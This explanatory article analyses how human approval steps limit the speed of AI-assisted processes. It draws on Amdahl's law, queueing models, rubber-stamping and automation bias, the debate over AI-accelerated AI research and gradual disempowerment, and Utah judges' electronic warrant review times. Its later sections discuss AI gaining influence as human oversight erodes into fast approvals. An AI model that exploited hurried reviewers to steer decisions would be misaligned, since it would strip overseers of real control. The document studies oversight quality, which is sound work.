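# Fast human approval of AI recommendations and the human limit on AI speed

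## How a human approval step limits the speed of an automated process

Many organisations let software prepare a decision but require a person to approve it before anything happens. A judge signs a search warrant that a program helped to draft. A doctor confirms the refusal of an insurance claim that an algorithm picked out. A programmer allows or forbids each command proposed by a coding agent, an artificial intelligence (AI) system that carries out programming work step by step. Engineers and lawyers call this arrangement a human in the loop. It gives somebody with authority the chance to stop a mistake, but it takes time. As AI does more of the preparatory work and does it faster, approval comes to account for most of the time the process takes. The person can also become faster by accepting the software's recommendation after looking at it for a few seconds, but then they still formally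 make the decision with much less scrutiny.

How much time this saves can be partly calculated from three durations. Machine work, M, is the time someone or something takes to do the analysis and produce a proposal. Waiting time, W, is how long the proposal sits before a person turns to it. Review time, R, is how long that person takes to look at it and approve or reject it. Waiting time and review time together make up the decision latency, the total delay added by the human decision. The two are easy to confuse, but a manager who spends four minutes reviewing a request may have left it in the inbox overnight.

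### Amdahl's law with a person in the process

Suppose AI does the machine work s times as fast and nothing else changes. The proposal used to take M + W + R and now takes M/s + W + R, so the speedup of the whole process is

speedup = (M + W + R) / (M/s + W + R)

As s grows, M/s approaches zero and the speedup approaches (M + W + R) / (W + R), which it cannot exceed however good the AI is.

This is Amdahl's law, which says that the part of a process that stays slow limits how much the whole can speed up. Gene Amdahl, a computer engineer then at IBM, made the argument against people who had high hopes for machines with many processors. Amdahl (1967) observed that "data management housekeeping" accounted for about 40% of the instructions that computers executed, and that this work seemed to be strictly sequential, so extra processors could not share it. A dedicated machine might halve the housekeeping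 but was unlikely to cut it to a third. Between 13% and 20% of the original work would therefore remain sequential, which Amdahl calculated would limit the whole machine to five to seven times the sequential rate. He concluded that effort spent on parallel speed was wasted without nearly equal progress on the sequential part.

Mathews (2026), in *Amdahl's law for AI agents*, an article on a software company's blog, applies the rule to AI, using H for the fraction of a workflow that needs human judgment. The maximum speedup is then 1/H, which is 2.5 if people account for 40% of the time, 5 if they account for 20%, and 10 if they account for 10%. Mathews's H is slightly broader than W + R because it also includes the times when an agent stops to ask what its user meant.

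For example, a case might take 100 hours, with 80 spent on analysis, 18 on waiting and 2 on review. The human part takes 20 hours, so the whole process can become at most 100/20, or 5, times faster. Making the analysis 10 times faster gives an overall speedup of 3.6. Making it 100 times faster gives 4.8, and 1,000 times faster gives 4.98. After that, better software can save almost no more time, and any further gain has to come from reducing the 20 human hours.

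| Change to the process | Analysis | Waiting | Review | Total | Speedup | Human share of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 h | 18 h | 2 h | 100 h | 1 | 20% |
| Analysis 100 times faster | 0.8 h | 18 h | 2 h | 20.8 h | 4.8 | 96% |
| The same, with review cut to 20 seconds | 0.8 h | 18 h | 20 s | 18.8 h | 5.3 | 96% |
| The same, with waiting cut to 12 minutes as well | 0.8 h | 12 min | 20 s | 1.01 h | 99 | 20% |
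| Waiting cut to 12 minutes, review left at 2 hours | 0.8 h | 12 min | 2 h | 3 h | 33 | 73% |

Cutting the review from two hours to 20 seconds removes nearly all of the scrutiny but raises the speedup only from 4.8 to 5.3, because the file still waits 18 hours for the reviewer. Cutting the wait as well raises it to about 99. In the last row, the reviewer picks up the file within 12 minutes and reads it for the full two hours, and the process runs 33 times faster than it did at the start. In this example, starting the review sooner helps far more than shortening it. The balance would differ with other numbers, and it is disputed whether human steps of this kind hold back AI across an economy, but the formula shows which quantities someone would have to measure.

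The table's last column illustrates a second idea, which the economist William Baumol published in the same year as Amdahl's paper. Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, divided the economy into two sectors. Output per hour of labour rises steadily in one of them, manufacturing being the obvious case, and stands still in the other. A half-hour piece for horn quintet takes two and a half hours of labour, and no invention will bring that down. Baumol then asked what happens if people go on wanting the two kinds of output in fixed proportions. Let K be the labour in the stagnant sector divided by the labour in the progressive one at the outset, and let the progressive sector become g times as productive. The stagnant sector's share of all labour is then

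Kg / (1 + Kg)

which creeps towards 1 as g grows.

An approval process fits the condition exactly, since every case needs one analysis and one decision. If the human work takes 20 hours and the analysis takes 80, K is 0.25. If the analysis then becomes a hundred times faster, g is 100 and the formula gives 25/26, or 96%. The human share of the total time rises from 20% to 96%, although the human work still takes 20 hours. Mathews writes that, to a programmer, half an hour of review is hardly noticeable after an agent has worked for two hours, but becomes the bottleneck once the agent needs 30 seconds.

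The analogy applies to only two of the 20 human hours in the example, because Baumol was writing about labour and its cost, and the other 18 hours are spent waiting. The two hours of work also resemble Baumol's stagnant services, such as teaching and live music, in how quality relates to labour. Baumol observed that people judge the quality of these services directly by the amount of labour that goes in, so they distrust attempts to economise on it. But a rushed approval is harder to notice than a rushed performance, because a signature given after 20 seconds looks the same as one given after two hours.

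### Why short reviews also shorten queues

Waiting and review times are often connected, although the table shows them as times an organisation can cut independently. A proposal waits partly because the reviewer is asleep, in a meeting or busy with other duties, and partly because other proposals are ahead of it. Shorter reviews greatly reduce the wait behind other proposals, but they don't make an absent or busy reviewer available sooner.

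The simplest model of a queue has one reviewer and proposals that arrive at random moments, independently of one another. Review times vary around their average, with many short ones and a few long ones (an exponential distribution, in the language of statistics). Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply the standard formula for such queues to people who check AI output:

mean wait = ρ / (1 − ρ) × (1 + c²) / 2 × mean review time

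Here ρ is the fraction of time the reviewer is busy, and c² is the variance of the review times divided by the square of their mean, which measures how much they vary. When review times are exponentially distributed, c² equals 1 and the middle factor drops out.

Suppose 18 proposals arrive per hour and each review takes three minutes on average. The reviewer is then busy for 54 minutes of every 60, so ρ is 0.9 and the mean wait is 9 × 3 minutes, or 27 minutes. The wait is this long because random arrivals come in clumps, and a reviewer with only six spare minutes an hour takes a long time to work off each clump. If reviews average 20 seconds instead, the reviewer is busy for six minutes an hour, ρ is 0.1, and the mean wait is one ninth of 20 seconds, about 2 seconds. Making reviews nine times shorter cuts decision latency from 30 minutes to 22 seconds, a factor of 81.

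The first term of the formula equals 1 when the reviewer is busy half the time, 4 at 80%, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. A small saving in review time therefore reduces waiting a lot when the reviewer is close to overload, and very little when the reviewer is mostly idle.

In the 100-hour case, the gain from faster review therefore depends on why the file was waiting. The formula gives an 18-hour wait before a two-hour review if the reviewer is busy 90% of the time, since 9 × 2 is 18. If the whole wait came from the queue, cutting reviews to 20 seconds would nearly eliminate it, and the speedup would rise to 124. If none of it came from the queue, the speedup would stay at 5.3.

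The model assumes that the reviewer is always on duty, never tires and has no other work. It also assumes that proposals arrive at the same average rate day and night, but real proposals come in bursts, which lengthen the queue. If every review took the same time, however, both waits would be half as long. The assumptions that matter more for AI are that the number of proposals does not change when the software gets faster and that an approved proposal never comes back.

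Faster software usually produces more proposals. Mathews points out that five agents working in parallel give a reviewer five times as much to review. In the example, that means 90 proposals an hour. At three minutes each, they would need four and a half hours of review every hour, and the queue would keep growing. At 20 seconds each, one reviewer would be busy half the time, and proposals would wait 20 seconds on average. Adding agents without adding reviewers therefore limits how long each review can take.

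Bartolucci and Vivo's main concern is that errors that slip through may return as work for the same people. In their illustration, AI assistance cuts the average human time per task from 1 hour to 0.85 hours, including later repairs, but the time varies much more from task to task. Most tasks need half an hour of checking, while a few come back and take far longer. Because this variation lengthens queues, tasks wait longer with AI than without it unless the team was already running at more than about three quarters of its capacity. Suppose that a reviewer spends 20 seconds on each proposal, and that one approval in 20 goes wrong and takes the same reviewer an hour to repair. Each proposal then takes 20 seconds of review plus, on average, 180 seconds of repair. At 18 proposals an hour, the reviewer has no spare time and the queue never settles. Spending three minutes on each review would have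 been quicker if it caught the errors. When an error harms somebody else, such as a patient or a suspect, and creates no repair work for the reviewer, the queue stays short and the formula doesn't account for the harm.

### Being in the loop and exercising judgment

People use the phrase "human in the loop" loosely. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies it to anyone who gives feedback, validates output, makes decisions or labels data. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) complain that writers use it to suggest safety without examining what the human oversight involves. For questions of speed, it is more useful to say that a human is in the loop only if an action cannot go ahead until that person approves it. Baum and Laux (2026) call this arrangement a gate in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*. They contrast it with a switch, usually called a human on the loop,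 where the system acts by default and a person watching can step in. The difference can be as small as changing "runs if you agree" to "runs in a minute unless you object".

People can also exert control beforehand by setting limits, such as a maximum order size or a list of permitted commands, which software enforces without asking anyone to approve each action. Baum and Laux call this "anticipatory" control and give the example of emergency braking in a car, which people can't interrupt but can adjust in advance by changing when it triggers. Pre-set limits bring both W and R to zero for each action inside the bounds. The 100-hour case would then take 0.8 hours, a speedup of 125, compared with 124 when the queue was gone but a 20-second approval remained. A 20-second approval therefore adds almost no time, and whether it is worth having depends on what the reviewer catches.

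An approval step guarantees only that somebody acts. Baum and Laux note that a person who must click "approve" on every decision, and does so without real judgment, is in the loop but does not oversee anything. This is usually called rubber-stamping, which means approving proposals without the scrutiny needed to tell good ones from bad ones. Rubber-stamping is hard to detect because careful and careless reviewers can have the same approval rate, the share of proposals they approve. If five of 100 proposals are bad, a careful reviewer rejects those five and approves 95. A careless reviewer who rejects five at random also approves 95. Their catch rates, the share of bad proposals they reject, differ widely. The careful reviewer's is 100%, while the careless reviewer's averages 5%. Calculating the catch rate requires knowing which proposals were bad, and outside experiments that knowledge often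 comes late or never.

Short review times are better evidence, though still indirect, since an expert may need only seconds for an easy case. But it is possible to calculate in advance whether reviewers have enough time for careful review. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states that the number of outputs multiplied by the time each one needs must not exceed the time reviewers have. If each of the 18 hourly proposals needs ten minutes of careful review, a reviewer would need three hours to get through one hour's proposals. The reviewer must either leave two thirds of them unread or give each one a third of the time it needs. The paper also cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners have fewer hours per application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid.

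Even a diligent reviewer may approve drafts without checking them. In the model of Bartolucci and Vivo, the reviewer weighs the harm from a missed error against the delay that checking imposes on everything else in the queue. The best policy is to check only drafts whose apparent error risk exceeds a threshold, and the threshold rises with congestion. In one of their calculations, risky drafts become more common, the queue lengthens, and the threshold rises from 11% to 33%, so scrutiny falls when there are more errors to find. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reaches a similar view without a mathematical model, describing approval of each decision as the strongest and slowest form of control, and one that degrades into rubber-stamping when volume is high.

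The time a proper review should take is harder to determine than these models imply. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which deals with policing, argues that checking a general-purpose AI's analysis properly means doing the analysis again. If that were true of the 100-hour case, R would rise from 2 hours to 80 and the total would be 98.8 hours instead of 100, leaving almost no speedup. The argument overstates the review needed for work that is easier to check than to do, which includes much programming, because tests can show whether code runs correctly. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) allows for this by assuming that checking takes a fixed amount of human effort per unit of output, and that the amount depends on how far the person trusts the agent. Automatic tests or a fully trusted agent could bring that effort close to zero. A reviewer who rubber-stamps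 the output also reduces the effort to zero, but without running tests or finding out whether the agent deserves that trust.

Research on this kind of trust began in aircraft cockpits. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, studied an engine shutdown in a flight simulation and concluded that more automatic checklists discourage crews from gathering information. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, recount the result: when an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, 75% complied, while 25% made the same mistake with a traditional checklist. The standard definition, from Mosier, Skitka and colleagues in 1998, is that people use the automated cue as a shortcut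 instead of looking for themselves. They distinguished errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong instruction, from errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the system did not report it. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA, found both among students on a simulated flying task. Students with an automated aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while those without one missed 0.18. The aided students also followed 3.92 of six wrong instructions on average, though they knew that their gauges were always right and that the aid was not. Yet about 89% of their responses over the whole task were correct, compared with 84% for the unaided students, which helps to explain why people keep using such aids. Later experiments have measured automation bias under time pressure.

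Automation bias and rubber-stamping overlap, but a reviewer can approve something hurriedly without being biased. Jovchevski and colleagues count a mistake as automation bias only if the person could realistically have obtained the contrary evidence. If a reviewer's workload leaves no time to look for it, they blame the way the organisation uses the system. A longer review gives an overloaded reviewer a chance to find the error, but it may do little for one who has already seen the contrary evidence and believes the machine anyway.

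## The dispute over whether human decisions cap how fast AI can gain influence

People disagree about what Amdahl's law implies for a whole economy or for AI research, where nobody has listed all the steps, though few dispute it for a single file handled by one person. Some writers expect the steps that stay human to hold AI back for a long time. Others expect the limit to hold only until AI does almost everything, after which progress would speed up abruptly. Both groups tend to assume that a human step takes about as long as it always did. If people can keep a decision and make it in seconds, AI could gain influence sooner than either group expects, and Amdahl's law would still hold.

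Influence here means how much outcomes depend on the software's recommendations. If a loan officer approves every application the software recommends, the software in effect determines who gets a loan, even though the bank's rules leave the decision to the officer.

### Why the cap might last

The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, an essay from 2023, builds on Baumol's argument about unbalanced growth. It considers an economy that produces only think-pieces and buildings. If AI makes writing 100 times faster but doesn't speed up construction, the economy may only double in size, because a think-piece is a poor substitute for a building. If the two activities take equal shares of the work and people want them in fixed proportions, output grows by a factor of 1/(0.5 + 0.005), or 1.98. Research can stall in the same way. Even if software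 summarises papers instantly, scientists still have to pipette fluids into test tubes and wait for a review board's approval.

The technical half of that essay, which suggested that AI methods might soon reach their limits, has held up badly compared with the half about institutions. The essay points out that London still pays Underground drivers nearly twice the national median wage, although the technology to replace at least part of their work has existed for decades.

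A similar argument arose in 2025 over *AI 2027*, a forecast of how AI might come to surpass people at every cognitive task. The forecasters estimated how long each stage would take if people did the research unaided, and then how much AI would speed it up. They estimated that the last stage would take 95 years of human research, or less than five months at 250 times the normal pace. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* objects that speedups this large require nearly every detail of the work to go faster. The forecast's largest multiplier is 2,000, which leaves at most one part in 2,000 of the work at human speed, or 72 seconds of a 40-hour week. Four 20-second approvals would exceed that, even without counting time spent waiting for the reviewer.

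One reader suggested that Amdahl's law might equally favour AI, which could excel at whatever people do worst. The essayist replied with an example in which AI research consists of 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the workload, and AI becomes better than people at 190 of them. The other ten still make up at least 1% of the work, so progress can become at most 100 times faster.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that the forecast's milestones rule this case out by definition. A "superhuman AI researcher" has to match the best people at any activity that would otherwise hold the research up, and it runs 30 times as fast as they do. Even if it were only as good as a person at the ten awkward activities, it would finish them 30 times as fast, and the ceiling would rise from 100 to 3,000. *Updates from comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a follow-up to the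 essay, accepts this and withdraws the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone. But AI may take longer to reach milestones this demanding, especially where tasks are messy and the results can't be checked automatically. The follow-up also doubts that research could go hundreds of times faster on a nearly fixed supply of chips, data and human experts.

Greenblatt's reply deals with steps that people perform because AI can't do them well enough, but people often perform approvals because a rule reserves that step for them. An AI that reads warrant applications better and faster than any judge still can't sign a warrant. So approvals could still cap how fast AI gains influence even after AI has overtaken people at everything else, as long as people keep taking their time over them.

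*AI 2027* gave another answer, which does apply to approvals. Amdahl's law assumes a fixed amount of work, but a better researcher may need to do less. If running experiments takes half of researchers' time and gets no faster, an AI that chooses much better experiments could still more than double the rate of progress. Similarly, software that makes better proposals needs fewer rounds of rejection and revision, so a reviewer can finish more projects without working faster. According to the essay, this happens to some extent but probably could not make up for every slow activity at once.

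### What happens close to full automation

By the same formula, a process runs twice as fast when half of it stops taking any time, and 100 times as fast when 99% of it does. Going from 99% to 99.9% makes the process ten times faster again. Because most of the gain comes at the very end, seeing AI take over half of a process and double its speed tells an observer little about how much faster the process will get as AI takes over the rest.

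People can therefore agree on the algebra and make opposite forecasts. The Gradient quotes the economist Matt Clancy, who writes that growth won't accelerate at all if some part of invention can't be automated. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, considers the opposite case, in which AI could replace any remote worker in AI development. Doubling the software's efficiency would let a company run twice as many of these AI researchers on the same chips. If doubling the research effort more than doubles efficiency, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and progress keeps accelerating. If it less than doubles efficiency, progress slows down because the easy discoveries run out faster than the workforce grows.

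Forethought estimates that the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months, probably faster than the research effort behind it grows. It argues that efficiency gains could reduce two obstacles, the limited computing power for experiments and the months it takes to train each new model. The analysis assumes that companies pursue their own short-term interests and that social factors don't slow them down. A laboratory where a person had to read the plan for every experiment before approving it would not fit this scenario.

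The speed at which AI gains influence may also have a limit that doesn't depend on humans. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a larger research workforce helps only if it can divide the work, avoid duplication and combine the results. Trammell, who heads economics at the research group Epoch AI, calls the means of doing this parallelization technology. In this account, useful research effort is the smaller of the effort available and the effort that current tools can coordinate. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test each improvement before starting on the next.

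Automated research faces two such constraints. Some computations have to wait for earlier ones to finish, so extra chips allow more experiments at once but don't shorten any of them. And a million AI researchers need to plan work that doesn't overlap and learn from each other's results. Trammell expects AI systems to be much easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge, but thinks this may be a large one-time gain. If coordination improves as fast as the workforce grows, the usual forecast of an explosion still holds. If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than technology in general, the explosion comes later. If it improves only enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell says researchers have barely studied which of these is true. Removing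 the last human step, such as approval, may therefore speed up a process less than Amdahl's law suggests if the AI researchers then have to wait for one another.

### How much AI research AI already does

The best evidence on automated AI research comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing employees at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The central estimate from benchmark scores is 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The estimate drops to 1.4 times when models from all developers are included.

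Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling overall progress takes roughly ten times as much research labour. Cotra is on METR's staff but did not work on the assessment. Capability depends on both algorithms and computing power, so if only the algorithms are speeding up, they have to improve two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, and computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to rise four- to ninefold. Cotra raises this to roughly tenfold to allow for discoveries becoming harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speedup of about 12.

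This resembles Amdahl's law in that a tenfold gain in one part yields a twofold gain overall, but Cotra's formula has no ceiling. Under that formula, 100 times the labour would make the search for algorithms go 10 times as fast. Under Amdahl's law, if experiments took half the time and got no faster, the search could never go more than twice as fast. With 10 times the labour, the two formulas give speedups of 3.2 and 1.8, which are hard to tell apart using estimates as rough as METR's. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that the evidence rules out the strongest bottleneck views, because progress doubled even though computing power did not grow any faster. Davidson still thinks a shortage of computing power could slow research later.

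The assessment's implications for human decisions are less clear. METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Outsiders therefore can't see the findings on human review. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published five months earlier, described human code review as the company's new bottleneck. METR's conclusion and Anthropic's earlier description can both be true if reviewers had since become faster, if the company had stopped asking them to review some of the code, or if review slowed the work without stopping it from accelerating.

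*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models are quickly getting better at skills relevant to AI research, and that these skills are becoming harder to measure. Anthropic cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work alone for at least 16 hours, near the upper limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. An agent that works longer without help needs approval less often, but gives the reviewer more to read each time.

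### Liang's model of novel decisions

Liang's model is meant to explain why human effort persists as agents improve. In the model, a task is a series of E small decisions, and a decision is novel if the agent cannot reliably predict what the person wants. Novelty in this sense is different from difficulty. A competent coding agent may be able to sort a million records but unable to predict whether its user would rather lose some old data or delay the launch by a week.

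The person has to specify the novel decisions, which are a fraction ν of the total. The person also spends effort on checking the output, correcting errors and dividing the work into pieces that the agent can handle. Liang assumes that each of these costs a fixed amount per decision, c_v, c_c and c_d. Total human effort is then

H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

A better agent reduces the sum in brackets. In Liang's simulations with 30% novel decisions, a basic agent needs 0.84 units of human effort per decision and a more capable one needs 0.36. A task of 5,000 decisions would take about 4,200 units with the basic agent and 1,800 with the more capable one. But a task twice as long still takes twice the effort with either agent. Human effort stops growing with the task only if all four terms reach zero, so Liang predicts that effort will either be proportional to the task or stay at a small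 fixed amount, such as the effort of stating a goal.

Most of this follows directly from the assumptions, and Liang calls the proportional result "essentially bookkeeping". The model assumes that decisions are independent, but one general instruction can settle many of them. It treats each decision as either novel or routine, although agents guess right some of the time. It assumes that checking requires inspection, which automatic tests can replace, and that the person already knows what they want, although many people find out by reacting to a draft. It also assumes that the agent learns nothing during the task, which Liang considers the assumption most likely to fail. If an agent learned its user's preferences so quickly that the chance of a novel decision fell as 1/t, where t counts the decisions so far, a task of 1,000 decisions would contain about 7.5 novel ones and a task of 10,000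 about 9.8. The sharp switch between two outcomes would then disappear, and Liang describes that switch as the prediction most likely to be wrong.

Liang's use of the definition also departs from it. The definition concerns what a person wants, but Liang treats frontier research as almost entirely novel and predicts that AI will be mediocre at it. In research, the goal is often easy to state even though nobody knows the answer. METR's finding that AI is already speeding up frontier AI development counts against that prediction, though the formula is compatible with a large drop in human effort per decision.

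The model does not apply to rubber-stamping, because a person who accepts the whole output after a glance spends the same few seconds on a task of 50 decisions as on one of 5,000. The task still involves novel decisions, but the agent settles them by guessing, and the person approves the guesses without noticing there was a choice.

### Keeping the decision and making it in seconds

If people widely approve AI recommendations quickly, AI gains influence without anyone transferring legal power to it. Judges would still issue warrants and officers would still authorise strikes, so someone who looked only at the rules would see no change.

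Competition is one reason firms might give up strict human oversight of AI, even if no AI seeks power. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that societies have served human interests partly because they needed human work and judgment to function. As AI comes to make better and faster decisions about investment, supplies and resources, firms that keep strict oversight would fall behind those that give it up, perhaps until they could no longer compete. Investors would prefer companies that can grow without hiring, and leaders who resisted would eventually lose their positions to those who did not.

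Kulveit and colleagues write about firms that cede control to AI. A firm can't do this openly where the law requires a human decision, but if nothing else delays a case, it can move nearly as fast by asking its approvers to be quick. A firm under competitive pressure therefore has little reason to campaign against required human approval, and some reason to keep it, since the firm can blame the approver when something goes wrong.

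The argument depends on several conditions, one of which is that the time saved matters to whoever chooses between the firms. Suppose a careful firm takes three hours to decide on an order and a hasty one takes one hour. If delivery then takes five days, the customer waits 123 hours instead of 121 and may never notice. But in a market where the first firm to act takes the whole profit, those two hours would determine which firm gets it.

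Another condition is that the hasty firm's mistakes don't cost it more than it saves. Suppose a careful review costs $200 in staff time, 5% of proposals are bad, and careful reviewers catch all of them while quick approvers catch none. Careful review then pays for itself if each bad proposal costs the firm more than $4,000. If the loss instead falls on a patient, a suspect or a bystander who cannot make the firm pay, the firm saves $200 on each proposal by skipping the review. Competition therefore favours hasty approval most where the harm falls on people outside the firm.

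A careful firm can also hire more reviewers, so that each file gets its two hours without waiting behind others. Its costs are then higher than its competitors', perhaps only slightly, but its disadvantage in speed is smaller.

Many approvers have no competitors. A court doesn't lose its cases to a faster court, and The Gradient notes that government agencies still make people repeatedly fill in the same personal details on paper. A backlog may push a public body to approve faster, as competition does elsewhere, but the body can also let people wait. Competitors can also agree on limits, or a legislature can impose them on every firm, for example by requiring a minimum wait before certain actions. No firm then loses business by being careful, unless its rivals can operate elsewhere. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence such rules, so the outcome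 depends on politics as well as economics. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios on different grounds, because they all assume uninterrupted technological progress.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument about competitive pressure rests mainly on incentives. It gives good reason to expect haste in some industries, but it doesn't establish how common haste is or how much speed it adds.

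### Delays that fast approval leaves in place

A quick approver removes the delay of one person's decision, but many projects need several people to agree, and each of them adds a wait. If each of five signatories has a 90% chance of responding within an hour, independently of the others, the chance that all five do is 59%. With ten signatories, it is 35%. The signatories may also want different things, in which case someone has to negotiate. The number of pairs who might disagree grows from 10 among five people to 45 among ten. Liang uses the same count of pairs as a measure of the work needed to coordinate a team, and adds that faster agents increase this work because each member produces more for the others to absorb.

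Physical work takes time no matter how quickly people approve it. Liang leaves it out of the model and gives the example of a perfect drug that an AI designs in seconds but that still needs years of clinical trials. Construction, shipping and hardware installation also take time. AI may eventually speed up some of this work through better robots or better planning.

Experiments take time even when they run entirely on a computer. A manager can approve a training run in a second, but the company may still wait months for the result. These waits add up when each experiment depends on the last, as Trammell describes. More efficient software can shorten them, as Forethought expects, but here too the gain comes from better technology, not from the approver.

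AI may well lengthen the delays caused by people who refuse to agree. An executive's quick approval of a building project doesn't bind the neighbours who oppose it. The Gradient cites a journalist's observation that an objector could use GPT-4, a model from 2023, to write a convincing 1,000-page objection in five minutes, which somebody then has to answer. It also quotes a lawyer who expected AI to put the thousand most likely complications into the first draft of a contract, and the parties to then argue over them for weeks. AI can also help answer objections, but an opponent with a right to be heard, or a veto, has no reason to hurry. The same is true of a foreign government or a rival company.

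These delays matter more for some kinds of influence than for others. An AI whose recommendations decide which insurance claims a company pays needs only the company's own approver to agree, but one that planned a new railway would depend on landowners, courts, several public bodies and construction work.

### What each view predicts

The competing views lead to different expectations for policing, insurance, trading, war and programming. If human decisions are a lasting cap, people should take about as long to decide as they did before the software arrived. Proposals should pile up in front of reviewers, and the total time should level off. In the 100-hour example, the process would end up about five times as fast as before, however good the software becomes.

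If the cap lifts only close to full automation, the large gains should appear where organisations have replaced individual approvals with pre-set limits. Processes that still require a signature should be nearly as slow as if the cap never lifted.

If people still make the decisions but do so in seconds, processes that require a human signature should run almost as fast as those that don't, even though the formal rules stay the same. Review times should fall most where there are many cases, where approvers don't bear the consequences of mistakes, and where a rival or a backlog adds pressure. Delays from waiting for other parties, physical work and opponents should remain.

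Short reviews alone would not prove that influence had passed to the software. It also matters how many bad proposals reviewers catch. If reviewers who take a few seconds still reject most of the bad proposals, people have become faster without giving up much control. If they approve bad proposals as readily as good ones, the software is making the decisions.

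## Judges approving electronic search warrants in Utah

In Utah's system for electronic search warrants, a police officer writes an application, a judge reads it on a screen and approves or rejects it, and the software records the time of each step. The system contains no AI, so the records show how fast judges approve applications written by people. This gives a baseline for cases where software makes the recommendation.

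The officer sets out the evidence in a sworn statement, called an affidavit, and the judge decides whether it establishes probable cause. James Blanch, a judge in the district that includes Salt Lake City, has described probable cause as just enough evidence for a reasonable person to think that a crime was likely and that the search would find evidence of it. The person the police want to search doesn't know about the application and can't oppose it, so the judge is the only independent check before the search.

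### What the electronic system sped up

Officers in Utah used to travel to see a judge in person for a warrant, which could take hours, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *New data show Utah judges are often spending less than three minutes*. The delay mattered most in drink-driving cases, because the suspect's body breaks down the alcohol in the meantime. Utah launched an electronic system in 2008. UCJIS's *eWarrants* (2025), a set of training slides, traces the system to a drink-driving case in which an officer took a suspect's blood without a warrant. An appeals court overturned the suspect's conviction for automobile homicide, but the Utah Supreme Court restored it. De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025) point out in *Unwarranted Warrants?*, the largest study of search warrants so far, that the urgency that excused the officer would probably not have existed if warrants had been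 easier to get.

An officer now fills in a template, and the system alerts the judge on call by text or email at any hour. Blanch told The Salt Lake Tribune that he changes his ringtone to something like an "air raid siren" for his week on duty. The judge opens the application and clicks a green thumbs-up or a red thumbs-down. Clicking the thumbs-up also generates the warrant, mostly from text already in the system.

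In 2016, half of the warrants took ten minutes or less from submission to approval, including both waiting and review. Electronic warrants saved time by shortening the wait, since judges already reviewed warrants quickly in person. Richard Van Duizend and colleagues observed 84 warrant proceedings in seven unnamed cities in 1980 and found a median review time of two minutes and 12 seconds (*The Search Warrant Process*, 1985). That is slightly less than the three minutes that judges in Utah later took on screen. The comparison is loose because the places and dates differ, but it gives no sign that reviewing on screen made judges faster.

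As in the 100-hour example, shorter reviews alone would have saved little. If the old trip took two hours and the review took three minutes, cutting the trip and the wait to seven minutes would make the process 12 times as fast. The process would still be more than five times as fast as before if judges then spent 15 minutes on each application.

Short reviews do little to shorten the queue in Utah either. The busiest district received about 15 applications a day and typically had one judge on call. Reviewing them at the study's mean of nine minutes each would take a little over two hours, so an application waits mainly because the judge is asleep or busy with other work, such as arrest warrants, protective orders or bail decisions. But spending 15 minutes on each would take nearly four hours a day, which gives a judge with those other duties a reason to hurry. Applications across the state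 also rose from about 27 a day in 2017 to 37 in 2019. De Figueiredo and colleagues suspect this is partly because the electronic system made applying easier.

### Review times and approval rates

The study covers 33,465 applications that more than 3,200 officers submitted to nearly 120 judges from March 2017 to January 2020. De Figueiredo and colleagues obtained the timestamps through a public-records request, which the state first refused and then granted on appeal. They downloaded the approved warrants by hand. The timestamps record to the second when the officer submitted the application, when the judge first opened it, when the judge decided, and when the officer served the warrant.

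Utah records when a judge opens a warrant application, so review time can be separated from waiting time. The researchers know of no other state that keeps this record. The Salt Lake Tribune editorial *Getting a warrant should be harder than it is* (2018), using earlier data, found that judges had granted only about two dozen of 8,400 warrants less than a minute after submission. In the later study, 3,684 of 33,465 reviews, or about one in nine, took a minute or less from the time the judge opened the application.

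| Outcome | Applications | Fastest tenth took at most | Median review | Three quarters took at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 29,817 | 0:57 | 2:50 | 5:13 |
| Rejected | 2,195 | 2:33 | 6:54 | 11:58 |
| Withdrawn by the officer | 1,453 | 0:30 | 6:32 | 19:06 |
| All | 33,465 | 0:57 | 3:03 | 5:54 |

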